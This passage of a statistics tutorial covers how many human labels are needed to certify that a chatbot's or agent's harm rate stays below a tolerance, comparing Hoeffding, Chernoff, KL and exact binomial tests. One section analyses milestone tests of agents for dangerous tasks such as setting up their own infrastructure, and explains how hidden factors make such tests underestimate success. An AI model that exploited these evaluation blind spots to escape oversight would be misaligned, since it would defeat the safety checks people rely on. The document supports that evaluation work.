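p̂ + √(2V ln(2/alpha)/n) + 7 ln(2/alpha)/(3(n − 1)),

where V is the sample variance. When every score is zero the middle term vanishes, but the last one remains, so the bound doesn't collapse as the normal approximation does. *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification* (2026) applies a bound of this type to a harder problem, certifying one decision rule from records collected under another. The records then carry unequal weights, but the proof limits their variance to a multiple of the event rate, so rarer events still have a smaller variance term.

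For a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 and a one-sided alpha of 5%, the methods compare as follows when the sample contains no harms.

| Method | Clean labels needed | Chance that a chatbot at the tolerance passes |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 1,497,867 | less than 1 in 10^650 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 8,609 | 0.02% |
| Bernstein | 7,983 | 0.03% |
| Chernoff | 5,992 | 0.25% |
| Exact (zero-harm test) | 2,995 | 5.0% |
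| Wilson | 2,703 | 6.7% |

### A valid minimum from the gap

All of these except Wilson's are sufficient sample sizes. A lower bound is instead a number of labels below which no test can reach the stated error probabilities. The gap between two rates gives a valid lower bound through the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one event.

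For a single yes/no label, the total variation distance between rates p and q is just the gap, |p − q|. For n independent labels it is at most n times the gap, a property called subadditivity. A test that certifies the better system with probability at least 1 − beta, and the worse one with probability at most alpha, needs a distance of at least 1 − alpha − beta. It follows that

n ≥ (1 − alpha − beta)/gap.

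Telling a rate of 0 from a rate of 0.001, with a 5% chance of each kind of error, takes at least 900 labels. The bound is also 900 for rates of 0.499 and 0.5, where the normal approximation gives about 2.7 million. The bound is so much lower there because adding up the distances treats all the labels as evidence in the same direction, while near one half they mostly cancel out.

When one of the rates is zero, the distance for n labels is exactly 1 − (1 − q)^n, so there is no need to add up single-label distances. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) uses this formula to find the minimum number of audit records needed to show that two stages of an AI security system ever fail on the same input. In the running example, the same argument raises the minimum from 900 to 2,302 labels, not far below the 2,995 that the zero-harm test requires.

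*Local Violation Certification for Linear Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) likewise proves that distinguishing a system with no violations from one with violation rate q takes on the order of 1/q samples. It points out that a sample of that size contains only a handful of violations, too few to describe a typical one.

The number of labels needed depends on the rates themselves as well as the gap between them, so no formula based on the gap alone could narrow the range much. For a gap of 0.001 and error probabilities of 5%, the actual requirement runs from about 3,000 labels when the rates are near zero to about 2.7 million when they are near one half. Total variation gives a minimum of 900 labels for this gap, and Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 6 million are enough for any pair of rates.

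### Pinsker's inequality in the wrong direction

The familiar claim that telling two rates apart takes a number of labels proportional to 1/gap² is correct when the rates are near one half. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) proves a bound of this kind for people who compare two AI answers. If they pick the better answer 52.5% of the time, identifying it with a 5% chance of error takes at least 324 labels.

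The claim fails for rare harms, and a common argument for it misuses Pinsker's inequality. Proofs of a minimum sample size often rely on KL divergence, the average evidence per label. Such a proof needs an upper limit on the KL divergence to show that each label carries little evidence. Pinsker's inequality gives a lower limit, 2 · gap². A lower limit can show that some number of labels is enough, as it does in deriving Hoeffding's inequality, but it can't show that a test needs that many.

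Li gives a minimum number of labels of ln(1/(2(alpha + beta))) divided by the KL divergence. In the running example, with rates of 0 and 0.001, the divergence is 0.0010005 and the minimum is 1,609 labels. Replacing the divergence with 2 · gap² would give about 805,000, which cannot be a minimum because the zero-harm test needs only 2,995.

A valid proof needs an inequality that runs the other way, such as

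kl(p,q) ≤ (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)).

For rates of 0 and 0.001, the right-hand side is 0.001001, almost exactly the true divergence. The resulting minimum sample size is proportional to q(1 − q)/gap². When q is near one half, q(1 − q) is about a quarter, so the minimum grows as 1/gap², as is commonly claimed. When the true rate is zero, the gap equals q, so the minimum grows only as 1/q.

Xing handles the direction correctly. Applied to all n labels together, Pinsker's inequality limits how well any test can tell the two cases apart, and the proof's bound has this form. A separate calculation then puts an upper bound on each label's KL divergence.

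A valid lower bound on sample size can mislead if its notation hides the factor q(1 − q), where q is the risk limit. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), which concerns when a language model should act and when it should hold back, states a minimum of order ln(1/delta)/gap². Its proof uses a KL divergence of about gap²/(2q(1 − q)), so the constant in the minimum contains q(1 − q). Leaving this factor out of the notation does no harm when the limit is fixed at 10%, but at a limit of 1 in 1,000 the constant is about 250 times smaller than at one half.

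Li writes the factor out, but then says the KL minimum and Hoeffding's sufficient sample size match up to a constant that depends on the confidence level. That is fair when the gap shrinks and the tolerance stays fixed, as with the 10% target in Li's experiments, but not when the harm is rare. With a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 and a true rate of 1 in 2,000, the minimum is about 8,300 labels, while Li's sufficient formula, (√ln(1/alpha) + √ln(1/beta))²/(2 · gap²), gives about 24 million. The exact test needs about 31,400, so nearly all of the discrepancy comes from Hoeffding's inequality.

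## The fewest labels any test can use

The exact test, which fixes its sample size in advance and counts harms, needs about 31,400 labels to certify a chatbot with a true harm rate of 1 in 2,000 against a tolerance of 1 in 1,000. A rule that checks the evidence after every label might need far fewer. The minimum based on the gap between the rates doesn't rule this out, since for this pair it is only 0.9/0.0005, or 1,800 labels.

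KL divergence gives a much higher minimum. Any rule with a false-certification probability of at most alpha, and power of at least 1 − beta at a true rate p below the tolerance q, must satisfy

E_p[N] ≥ kl(1 − beta, alpha) / kl(p,q),

where N is the number of labels the rule uses and E_p[N] is its average when the true rate is p. With both errors at 5%, the numerator is 2.65 and the denominator is 0.0001536, so no rule can average fewer than about 17,260 labels on this chatbot.

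Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014) proved the general result behind this bound in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*. They studied an agent that repeatedly samples from several options with unknown average payoffs to find the best ones. Certifying a harm rate is the simpler case of a single option. They used a change of measure, which compares the probability of the same event under two assumptions, here that the harm rate is p and that it is q.

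### From one label to a verdict

The proof starts with the log-likelihood ratio of one label, which measures the evidence that label provides. In the running example, a harmless label adds ln(0.9995/0.999), or about 0.0005, in favour of the lower rate. A harmful label subtracts ln 2, or 0.693, so one harmful label cancels about 1,385 harmless ones. If the true rate is p, the average evidence for the lower rate is kl(p,q) per label.

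The next step is to add up the labels. Write L for the total evidence after N labels. If N is fixed, the average of L is N times kl(p,q). If the evaluator decides as she goes whether to continue, she still has to choose to take the next label before she sees it. Every label she takes therefore adds kl(p,q) on average, whatever the earlier labels were. This gives Wald's identity,

E_p[L] = E_p[N] · kl(p,q).

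She then uses all the labels to reach a verdict, either certify or refuse. By the data-processing inequality, summarising data can't increase the average evidence in it. The verdict is a yes/no outcome, so KL divergence measures its evidence too. If the rule certifies with probability a when the harm rate is p and probability b when it is q, the verdict carries kl(a,b) of evidence on average, so the labels must carry at least that much.

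Kaufmann and colleagues prove this step directly. A record with total evidence L is e^(−L) times as probable at rate q as at rate p. To get b, we can therefore take the records that lead to certification at rate p, average e^(−L) over them, and multiply by a. The average of an exponential is never less than the exponential of the average (Jensen's inequality), so

b ≥ a · exp(−E_p[L | certify]), which means E_p[L | certify] ≥ ln(a/b).

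The same argument for refusals gives E_p[L | refuse] ≥ ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)). Weighting the two by how often each verdict occurs at rate p gives

E_p[L] ≥ a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) = kl(a,b).

The error limits require a to be at least 1 − beta and b to be at most alpha. If 1 − beta is larger than alpha, raising a or lowering b within these limits increases kl(a,b), so its smallest possible value is kl(1 − beta, alpha). Combining this with Wald's identity and dividing by kl(p,q) gives the bound.

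With both errors at 5%, "certify" is 19 times as probable at rate p as at rate q, and "refuse" is 19 times as probable at rate q as at rate p. We measure the evidence from a verdict by the natural logarithm of this ratio, which is 2.944. At rate p the verdict is correct 95% of the time and wrong 5% of the time, and wrong verdicts count as negative evidence, so the average evidence is 0.95 × 2.944 − 0.05 × 2.944, or 2.65.

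Pinsker's inequality could replace kl(a,b) with 2(a − b)². The substitution is valid here because this side of the argument needs a lower limit on kl(a,b), but Kaufmann and colleagues advise against it for small error probabilities. In the running example, it reduces 2.65 to 1.62 and the minimum to about 10,550 labels. The substituted value can't exceed 2, however strict the error limits are, while the true value is 6.9 if both errors are 0.1%. When the two errors share a limit delta, Kaufmann and colleagues instead use the simpler expression ln(1/(2.4 · delta)), which gives 2.12 at 5%, or about 13,800 labels. A published minimum may therefore be lower than the full formula's because it uses this simplification.

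Alpha affects the minimum more than beta does, because E_p[N] counts only the labels used on the better chatbot. Cutting alpha from 5% to 1% raises the minimum from about 17,260 labels to 27,200, while cutting beta to 1% with alpha still at 5% raises it only to 18,950. For a chatbot exactly at the tolerance, the minimum is kl(alpha, 1 − beta)/kl(q,p), which is about 13,700 labels with both errors at 5% and 21,600 if beta is 1%. A test of fixed size uses the same number of labels on both chatbots, so it has to satisfy both bounds.

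### Which rules the bound covers

The proof does not depend on how the rule reaches its verdict. The evaluator can check the results after every label, make random choices, give early labels more weight or start from a prior belief. Kaufmann and colleagues require only that she is certain to stop eventually. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality and Chernoff's analysis of error rates give other limits for tests of fixed size, but neither is needed here.

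The bound applies to the average number of labels, so a particular run can end well before 17,260 labels. A rule could stop early on the clearest samples and take more labels on the others, as long as the average doesn't fall below the minimum.

The Bayesian calculation based on Zhao, Robu and colleagues' method starts from 90% prior confidence and needs only 830 clean labels. It can go below this minimum because it doesn't hold alpha to 5%. A chatbot with a harm rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would produce 830 clean responses in a row, and so pass, about 44% of the time.

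The assumptions about the labels matter more. The proof assumes that the labels are independent and correct, that the items are drawn at random from the population, and that the evaluator has no other information. If several responses come from one conversation and tend to be harmful together, each label usually adds less evidence than the formula assumes, so more labels are needed. Labelling errors usually raise the number too, because they tend to make systems with different harm rates harder to tell apart.

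Extra information can reduce the number of human labels needed. An AI judge's scores might show which responses most need a human label, and an engineer might be able to prove that some inputs never cause harm. The bound applies to tests that rely only on random human labels, so a method that uses fewer labels than the bound must use other evidence or offer a weaker guarantee. An auditor who sees a sample size far below the bound should ask which it does.

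### When the system never does harm

If the true rate is zero and the rule must always certify such a system, the bound becomes

E_0[N] ≥ ln(1/alpha) / −ln(1 − q).

This expression also sets the size of the zero-harm test, which is 2,995 labels in the running example. Apart from rounding, no other rule can use fewer labels for a harmless chatbot.

Putting p = 0 into the general formula gives the right answer, but the proof above doesn't justify it. Kaufmann and colleagues assume that any result possible at one harm rate is also possible at the other, but a harmful label is possible at rate q and impossible at rate zero. Under their assumption, a rule that is certain to certify at one rate must also be certain to certify at the other. The zero-harm test is certain to certify at rate zero but has only a 5% chance of certifying at rate q.

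Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, therefore prove the zero case separately. If the chatbot never does harm, every label is harmless, and the rule certifies after some number N of them. N can vary only if the rule uses its own random choices, such as coin tosses. A chatbot at the tolerance produces the same N harmless labels with probability (1 − q)^N, and the rule then certifies it too. The rule might also certify it after other records, so its false-certification probability is at least the average of (1 − q)^N. That average can't exceed alpha, and by Jensen's inequality

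(1 − q)^(E_0[N]) ≤ E_0[(1 − q)^N] ≤ alpha.

Taking logarithms gives the bound. The proof can consider just the record with no harms, which is the only one a harmless chatbot can produce. Including records with a harm could only raise the chance of false certification, so the bound holds without them.

Letting the rule refuse a harmless chatbot 5% of the time would hardly reduce the number of labels needed. A test of fixed size would still need 2,943, and that number would be enough only if the test refused one clean sample in twenty at random. This is a stronger lower bound than the 2,302 labels from the total variation distance, because that calculation limits only the sum of the two errors.

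### Rarity and closeness to the tolerance

When both rates are small, the KL divergence has a simpler form. The logarithm of (1 − p)/(1 − q) is then very close to q − p, and 1 − p is close to 1, so

kl(p,q) ≈ p ln(p/q) + q − p.

Let r = p/q be the true rate as a share of the tolerance. Substituting p = rq gives

kl(p,q) ≈ q(1 − r + r ln r).

The first factor, q, depends only on how rare the harm must be, and the second only on how close the system comes to the tolerance. At a tolerance of 1 in 1,000, the approximation is accurate to about 0.1%. The table uses the full formula, with both error rates set to 5%, and compares the minimum with the size of a fixed test that works.

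| True rate as a share of the tolerance, r | True rate | Minimum average labels, any rule | Labels for a fixed-size test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | about 3,950 | 6,294 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 2,000 | about 17,260 | about 31,400 |
| 0.9 | 9 in 10,000 | about 511,500 | about 1.03 million |

The first two fixed sizes come from the exact test and the third from the normal approximation. The fixed-size tests need 1.6 to 2 times the minimum number of labels, so the minimum is a fair guide to how many labels are needed in practice. Much of the difference comes from setting the sample size in advance, since Wald's sequential test, which checks after every label, can come much closer to the minimum on average.

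If the tolerance becomes ten times stricter and r, the ratio of the true rate to the tolerance, stays the same, the minimum number of labels rises about tenfold. Moving the true rate from half the tolerance to nine-tenths of it multiplies the minimum by about 30. Near the tolerance, 1 − r + r ln r is roughly (1 − r)²/2, so halving the gap between the true rate and the tolerance requires about four times as many labels.

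A harm rate close to the tolerance can therefore add far more labels than a strict tolerance does. With a tolerance of 1 in 100,000, a chatbot whose harm rate is a tenth of the tolerance needs at least 396,000 labels on average. With a tolerance a hundred times looser, 1 in 1,000, a chatbot whose harm rate is nine-tenths of the tolerance needs at least 511,500.

If a chatbot only just meets the tolerance, improving the chatbot may be a better choice for its developer than paying for more labels. Halving a harm rate of 0.9 in 1,000 reduces the minimum from about 511,500 labels to 13,900. Relaxing the tolerance also reduces the minimum, but the certificate then supports a weaker claim.

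The evaluator has to guess r when she plans the test, perhaps from earlier tests of similar systems. If she guesses too low, her rule still limits the chance of false certification to 5%, but she will reject an acceptable chatbot more often than she planned.

### Testing a changed agent

*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the bound to an AI agent that is already in use. An organisation wants to change the agent, for example by adding a gate that refuses risky actions and lets the agent try again, and must first decide whether the changed agent is safe enough. It could run the changed agent on new tasks and label each run, or episode, as harmful or harmless. If the episodes are independent, the formula already given, with the harm ceiling as the tolerance, gives the minimum average number of episodes needed.

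*AGENT-RISK* also gives a weaker bound based on the variance, kl(1 − beta, alpha) · q(1 − q)/gap². It is easier to calculate, but in the running example it gives only about 10,600 labels, compared with 17,260 from the full bound, and near the tolerance it gives about half the full bound. The full bound can't be much too low, because the paper's guarantee for Wald's sequential test works out to at most about 19,500 labels on average in the same example, only 13% more.

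The organisation can also reduce the number of new runs by using logs of the agent's past behaviour. If the gate would never have acted in a logged episode, that episode shows what the changed agent would have done, provided the change affects nothing else and the agent doesn't anticipate the gate. If the gate would have acted, the log doesn't show what the agent would do after a refusal, but the organisation can restore a saved copy of the agent's environment at that point and rerun only the rest of the episode.

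The same argument gives a minimum number of reruns, but with different rates in the denominator. Suppose the log is enough to classify a share q₀ of episodes as harmful but leaves a share m unresolved. The reruns then have to distinguish the actual harm rate among the unresolved episodes from (q − q₀)/m, the rate that would bring the total harm rate to the ceiling q.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues tested two such gates on an agent that ran commands in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Harm meant executing a command that broke a stated policy, and the ceiling was 25%. For the stricter gate, a log of 7,200 episodes showed only that the harm rate would lie between 10.0% and 45.1%. Reruns gave an estimate of 15.8%, and later live tests gave 16.5%. With the rerun figures and both error rates at 5%, a test needs at least about 106 new live episodes or 17 reruns. These minimums assume that the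 log's shares are known exactly and that the restored copies are perfect.

The saving was smaller in practice. With the reruns, the paper's decision rule approved the stricter gate and rejected the other, as the live tests did. With the log already available, this took half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to reach both decisions 90% of the time. The rule also required a minimum rate of task success, which the formula leaves out.

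Suppose that, for a much rarer harm, a log shows that 90% of episodes are harmless but leaves the other 10% uncertain. A total harm rate of 1 in 2,000 then means 1 in 200 among the uncertain episodes, and a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 means 1 in 100. The ratio r is still one half, but both rates are ten times higher, so the minimum falls from about 17,260 live episodes to about 1,710 reruns. Someone still has to establish that the 90% are harmless. *AGENT-RISK* used a mechanical checker to label harm. If people had to read every logged episode instead, the reruns would save agent time but not much labelling.

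Reruns also help only if the restored episodes behave like real ones. If their harm rate could be off by 0.1 percentage points in this example, the minimum rises to about 2,480. If it could be off by 0.5 points, the error could be as large as the difference between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100. Zhao, Xu and colleagues prove that past this threshold, no number of reruns lets a rule certify the safe agent more often than it might certify an unsafe one. The threshold is this low because the harm is rare. For the stricter gate in their experiment, it was about 26 points.

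### Harms that take several steps

Some dangerous tasks require an agent to pass several milestones in order, such as the steps needed to set up its own infrastructure. Evaluators often test each milestone separately, starting the agent from a prepared state. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the result a clean sheet if every run fails. They ask what a clean sheet shows about a campaign, in which the agent makes many attempts at the task and each attempt is one try at one milestone.

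If the agent must succeed at four milestones in a row, success at the whole task can be unlikely even when each milestone has a fairly high success rate. A 1 in 1,000 chance of success on a single pass corresponds to a success rate of about 18% at each milestone. Under the paper's assumptions, four failed runs at each milestone, 16 in all, are enough to certify at an alpha of 5% that the chance is no higher than 1 in 1,000. Testing only complete passes would take 2,995 failed runs. The lower bound still holds, but each failed run is now evidence against a success rate of 18% instead of 0.1%, which makes it much stronger evidence.

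With more than one pass, the result depends on how much progress a failed attempt erases. Under full reset, any failure sends the agent back to the beginning, while under full retention the agent keeps every milestone it has passed. If each milestone has a small success rate p, the chance of finishing k milestones within B attempts is about B · p^k under full reset and (Bp)^k/k! under full retention.

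Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to published results in which two Google models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra, each failed all ten unaided runs at each of four milestones. They ask how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1 in 100, at 97.5% confidence.

| What a failed attempt erases | Attempts certified |
|---|---|
| All progress | 169 by a formula, 185 with a computer-assisted proof |
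| Nothing | 10 |

Forty failures at this confidence level are compatible with a success rate of 8.8% at every milestone. At that rate, the chance of four successes in a row is about 1 in 16,600. Under full reset, 169 attempts contain 166 places where such a run could start, which brings the total chance to just under 1%. Under full retention, the successes don't have to be consecutive, and the chance of at least four in ten attempts is about 0.8%. With eleven attempts, it exceeds 1%.

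The difference between full reset and full retention grows with the number of attempts. To certify a completion chance of at most 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, with four milestones and 97.5% confidence, an evaluator needs about 1,200 failed runs under full reset and about 16 million under full retention. Doubling the number of attempts raises the number of runs needed by about 19% under full reset and doubles it under full retention. With one saved checkpoint halfway, the number of runs needed falls between these two and grows roughly with the square root of the number of attempts.

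The paper's lower bound for these tasks has the same form as the bound for a harmless chatbot, which is ln(1/alpha) divided by the evidence in one failed run. Many combinations of milestone success rates could make a campaign unsafe, so the evaluator has to divide her runs to guard against the one that is hardest to detect. A plan with fixed numbers of runs can come within k runs of the minimum. For rare risks, the best plans divide nearly all the runs equally among the milestones in stretches that the agent is still unlikely to finish. They use almost none on stretches it would almost certainly finish within the allowed attempts.

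All of these savings depend on the strong assumption that an agent's chance of success at each milestone never rises above its rate in the tests, whatever happened earlier in the campaign. Suppose some hidden factor, such as the agent finding the right tool, makes it succeed at all four milestones in 18% of campaigns and fail at all of them in the rest. Tests that start each milestone in a fresh campaign would still show an 18% success rate at each one. But the agent would complete the whole task on a single pass in 18% of campaigns, about 180 times the certified limit of 1 in 1,000.

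Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a two-step version of this example and say that the tests don't check the assumption. The assumption can also fail if the agent learns between attempts, or if the prepared states differ from the ones it reaches by itself. A separate assumption, that the agent has to pass every milestone, would fail if there were another route to the goal. They cite Højmark and colleagues, who found that milestone-based estimates can understate how often an agent completes the whole task.

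## The two approaches compared on one example

Suppose the evaluator expects her chatbot's harm rate to be 1 in 2,000 and wants to certify it against a tolerance of 1 in 1,000, with a 5% chance of each error. Depending on the formula, the number of labels she needs comes out at anywhere from 1,800 to 24 million.

In the table, "necessary" marks a lower bound, "sufficient" marks a sample size that a formula guarantees is enough, and "achieved" marks a test whose error probabilities come from direct calculation. All figures assume correct, independent labels.

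| Method | Labels | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation, added label by label | 1,800 | Necessary |
| Bretagnolle–Huber | 10,480 | Necessary |
| Pinsker | 10,550 | Necessary |
| Variance-based bound | 10,590 | Necessary |
| Full KL bound | 17,260 | Necessary, on average |
| Hellinger | 19,340 | Necessary for fixed-size tests |
| Exact test, up to 22 harms | 31,410 | Achieved |
| Chernoff | 69,560 | Sufficient |
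| Bernstein | 77,800 | Sufficient |
| Hoeffding | about 24 million | Sufficient |

### The exact test

If the evaluator fixes the number of labels in advance, her best rule is to certify when she finds c harms or fewer. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which says that no fixed-size test does better than comparing the likelihood ratio with a cutoff. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) starts from this classical result. Here the likelihood ratio depends on the labels only through the number of harms, so comparing the ratio with a cutoff is equivalent to comparing the number of harms with c.

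She has to choose c and the number of labels n together, so that

Σ (from k = 0 to c) C(n,k) · 0.001^k · 0.999^(n−k) ≤ 0.05, and

Σ (from k = 0 to c) C(n,k) · 0.0005^k · 0.9995^(n−k) ≥ 0.95.

For each c, the first condition limits false certification by setting a minimum n. The second ensures adequate power by setting a maximum n, because an acceptable chatbot is more likely to exceed c harms as the number of labels grows.

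| Harms allowed, c | Fewest labels for 5% false certification | Most labels for 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 102 |
| 3 | 7,752 | 2,733 |
| 10 | 16,960 | 12,340 |
| 21 | 30,240 | 29,790 |
| 22 | 31,410 | 31,440 |

The minimum stays above the maximum until c reaches 22, so the smallest test that works has about 31,410 labels.

The evaluator can quickly check the minimum number of labels with a printed chi-squared table, because the number of rare harms nearly follows a Poisson distribution. The evaluator looks up the upper 5% value for 2(c + 1) degrees of freedom, halves it and divides by the tolerance. For three harms (c = 3), *Upper tail probabilities of chi-squared distributions* lists 15.5073, which gives 7,754 labels, two more than the exact calculation.

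A sample with exactly 22 harms passes this test on weak evidence, because it is only about 1.6 times as probable at a rate of 1 in 2,000 as at 1 in 1,000. A sample with 23 harms is slightly more probable at the higher rate. The 5% limit on false certification still holds, because it applies across all the samples that a chatbot at the tolerance might produce. Reporting the harm count along with the verdict lets readers distinguish a narrow pass from a clear one.

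### Why the lower bounds are too low

The full KL bound also covers rules that stop labeling as soon as the evidence is clear, which a fixed-size test can't do. After 31,410 labels from the better chatbot, the evidence for the lower rate averages 4.8 in natural-log units, but a verdict with a 5% error rate needs only 2.65.

A different inequality gives a higher minimum for fixed-size tests. It uses the Hellinger affinity, which measures how much two distributions overlap. For one yes/no label it is

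A = √(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)),

and for n independent labels it is A^n. Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, includes a proof that the total variation distance is at most √(1 − A^(2n)). The two error limits require a distance of at least 0.9, so n must be at least 19,340. The exact test needs 62% more than that.

Stricter error limits widen the difference between fixed-size and adaptive tests. With a 5% limit on each error, the exact test needs 1.8 times the KL minimum. With a 0.1% limit, it needs about 111,700 labels, 2.5 times the minimum of 44,900. The ratio approaches 3.6 as the limits approach zero.

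The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality also connects KL divergence to total variation. Canonne gives the original form, in which the distance is at most √(1 − e^(−n · kl(p,q))), and a weaker one from a textbook by Tsybakov. Tsybakov's form is easier to turn into a sample size:

alpha + beta ≥ ½ · e^(−n · kl(p,q)), which means n ≥ ln(1/(2(alpha + beta)))/kl(p,q).

The numerator is ln 5, or about 1.61. Dividing it by 0.00015355 gives a minimum of 10,480 labels. The original form gives 10,820. Much of the loss comes from the constant ½. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) replaces it with e^(−1/e), about 0.69, which raises the minimum to 12,600. A more complicated inequality by Vajda, which Canonne also quotes, raises it to 13,000.

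Better constants can't close the whole gap to 17,260, because these inequalities limit only the sum of the two errors to 10%, while the full KL bound limits each error to 5%. The inequalities therefore also apply to a test that has a false certification rate of almost 10% and almost never refuses the better chatbot. Such a test could be consistent with an average of about 15,000 labels, so no inequality of this kind can give a higher minimum.

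Pinsker's inequality and Bretagnolle–Huber give nearly the same answer here by coincidence. According to *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024), Bretagnolle–Huber is tighter when the total KL divergence exceeds about 1.6, and both inequalities require a total very close to that in this example. With errors of 0.1%, Pinsker's minimum rises only to about 13,000 labels, while Bretagnolle–Huber's rises to 36,000. Canonne recommends Bretagnolle–Huber for this reason.

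The variance-based bound uses the full numerator of 2.65 but overstates the evidence per label as 0.00025 instead of 0.00015. Summing total variation distances overstates it much more.

### Why the sufficient sizes are too large

The Chernoff bound limits the probability that an observed harm rate falls far from the true one. Gerbessiotis (2025), in *A survey of Chernoff and Hoeffding bounds*, derives it by applying Markov's inequality to an exponential of the harm count and then choosing the exponential that gives the smallest bound. For any cutoff r between the two rates,

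- a chatbot at the tolerance q has an observed rate of r or less with probability at most exp(−n · kl(r,q)), and
- a chatbot at the lower rate p has an observed rate of r or more with probability at most exp(−n · kl(r,p)).

With equal error limits, the evaluator needs the fewest labels when the two exponents are equal. Solving for r gives

r = ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) / (ln(q/p) + ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))) = 0.0005004/0.69365 = 0.000721.

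Both divergences are then 0.00004307, a value called the Chernoff information. Setting exp(−0.00004307n) equal to 5% gives n = ln(20)/0.00004307, or about 69,560 labels, with a cutoff of 50 harms. As a rate, the cutoff is slightly below the midpoint of 0.00075 because harm counts vary more at the higher rate. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes the same asymmetry in confidence intervals built from this bound.

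This plan is more cautious than the evaluator required, which was an error rate of 5% in each direction. By direct calculation, with 69,560 labels and a cutoff of 50, a chatbot at the tolerance passes about 0.9% of the time, and one at half the tolerance fails about 0.6% of the time.

The Chernoff bound is loose because it keeps only the exponential part of the probability and omits a factor in front of it. For the 22-harm test, it puts the false-certification probability at 21%, about four times the true value of 5%. Zhu, Li and Hayashi restore the missing factor in *Nearly tight universal bounds for the binomial tail probabilities* (2022). Their formulas put the same probability between 4.9% and 5.8%, without adding up the 23 binomial terms.

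This omission matters less when the errors must be very small. *Improving Pearson's chi-squared test* (2023) explains that the Chernoff bound has the correct exponent in the limit of large samples (Cramér's theorem). With each error limited to 0.1%, the Chernoff sample size is about 160,400, or 1.4 times the exact test's 111,700, compared with 2.2 times the exact size at 5%.

"The Chernoff bound" can refer to several formulas, so an evaluator who sees the name in a plan should check which one it uses. Gerbessiotis's survey lists simplified versions with exponents of −δ²nq/2 for counts below the expected count and −δ²np/3 for counts above it, where δ is the relative deviation from the expected count. In the running example, these versions give about 83,450 labels. The survey also presents exp(−2n · gap²) as an alternative Chernoff formulation, but this is Hoeffding's inequality for yes/no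 labels, and it gives 24 million labels.

Hoeffding's inequality requires 763 times as many labels as the exact test. It requires 345 times as many as the Chernoff bound, mostly because it uses the worst-case variance, and the Chernoff bound requires 2.2 times as many as the exact test.

The Chernoff formula with a single error level can also mislead when the two mistakes matter differently. Pensia and colleagues illustrate this by comparing a rate of zero with a small positive rate. Suppose 99% of the systems an evaluator tests do harm at the tolerated rate of 1 in 1,000, the other 1% never do harm, and she wants to be wrong about at most 0.1% of all systems. A zero-harm test then needs about 6,900 labels. If the proportions are reversed, it needs only about 2,300, because only 1% of the systems can be falsely certified. The Chernoff formula gives about 6,900 in both cases.

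More general formulas can account for such differences, but they leave a wide range. *The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints* (2025) proves upper and lower limits that differ by a factor of four. If the two harm rates are equally likely beforehand, the result applies only to average errors of at most about 3%, so it doesn't cover the 5% example. At an average error of 1%, the limits are 22,800 and 91,100 labels, while the exact test with 1% for each error needs about 63,200. A factor-of-four range is useful for proving how requirements grow, but it is too imprecise for an evaluator with a labelling budget.

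### Other tolerances and rates near one half

The next table repeats the comparison at other tolerances, allowing a 5% chance of each error. In the first three rows, the true rate is half the tolerance. The last row uses the same gap as the running example, 0.0005, but at rates close to one half. The exact test's figure in that row comes from the normal approximation.

| Tolerance | True rate | KL bound | Exact test | Hoeffding | Exact ÷ KL | Hoeffding ÷ exact |
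|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 1,710 | 3,140 | 240,000 | 1.8 | 76 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 17,260 | 31,410 | 24 million | 1.8 | 763 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 172,700 | 314,100 | 2.4 billion | 1.8 | 7,630 |
| 0.5 | 0.4995 | 5.3 million | 10.8 million | 24 million | 2.0 | 2.2 |

The ratio between the number of labels required by the exact test and by the KL bound hardly changes as the tolerance gets stricter. The exact test allows 22 harms at all three tolerances, so a stricter tolerance only increases the number of responses the evaluator has to label. The ratio of Hoeffding's label count to the exact test's grows as 1/q.

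For rates near one half, the worst-case variance is almost equal to the true variance, so Hoeffding and Chernoff both give about 24 million labels. The remaining factor of 2.2 comes from the missing term in front of the exponential.

Human comparisons of AI models often fall in this range. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, studies votes on which of two models gave the better answer, where a rate of 50% means voters have no preference. Lee plans the number of votes with a mean-gap formula, 2.63/gap², where the gap is the distance from 50%. The formula is for a two-sided test with a 5% error limit and 90% power. If voters prefer one model 56% of the time, it gives 731 votes. Hoeffding's inequality would give about 1,640, again a little over twice as many.

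Small gaps are common. Among pairs of models with at least 200 votes on Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site, Lee found that 17.6% had a preference within 10 percentage points of an even split. Lee cautions that the theory supports the number of votes needed growing as 1/gap², but not the constant 2.63. The theory's lower bound, from the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, is 167 votes for the 56% example, less than a quarter of the planning figure.

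The rule would require far too many labels if applied to rare harms. For rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, it gives 10.5 million labels. A normal approximation with the same error limits and the correct variances gives about 32,900.

### Choosing a number

An evaluator can use the KL bound to rule out a labeling budget that is too small. If she can afford only 12,000 labels, no rule that relies on random human labels can meet both 5% limits in the running example, however it decides when to stop. The Bretagnolle–Huber and Pinsker bounds don't rule out this budget, because both are below 12,000. A budget of 25,000 is above the KL bound but too small for a fixed-size test, so she would need a sequential rule.

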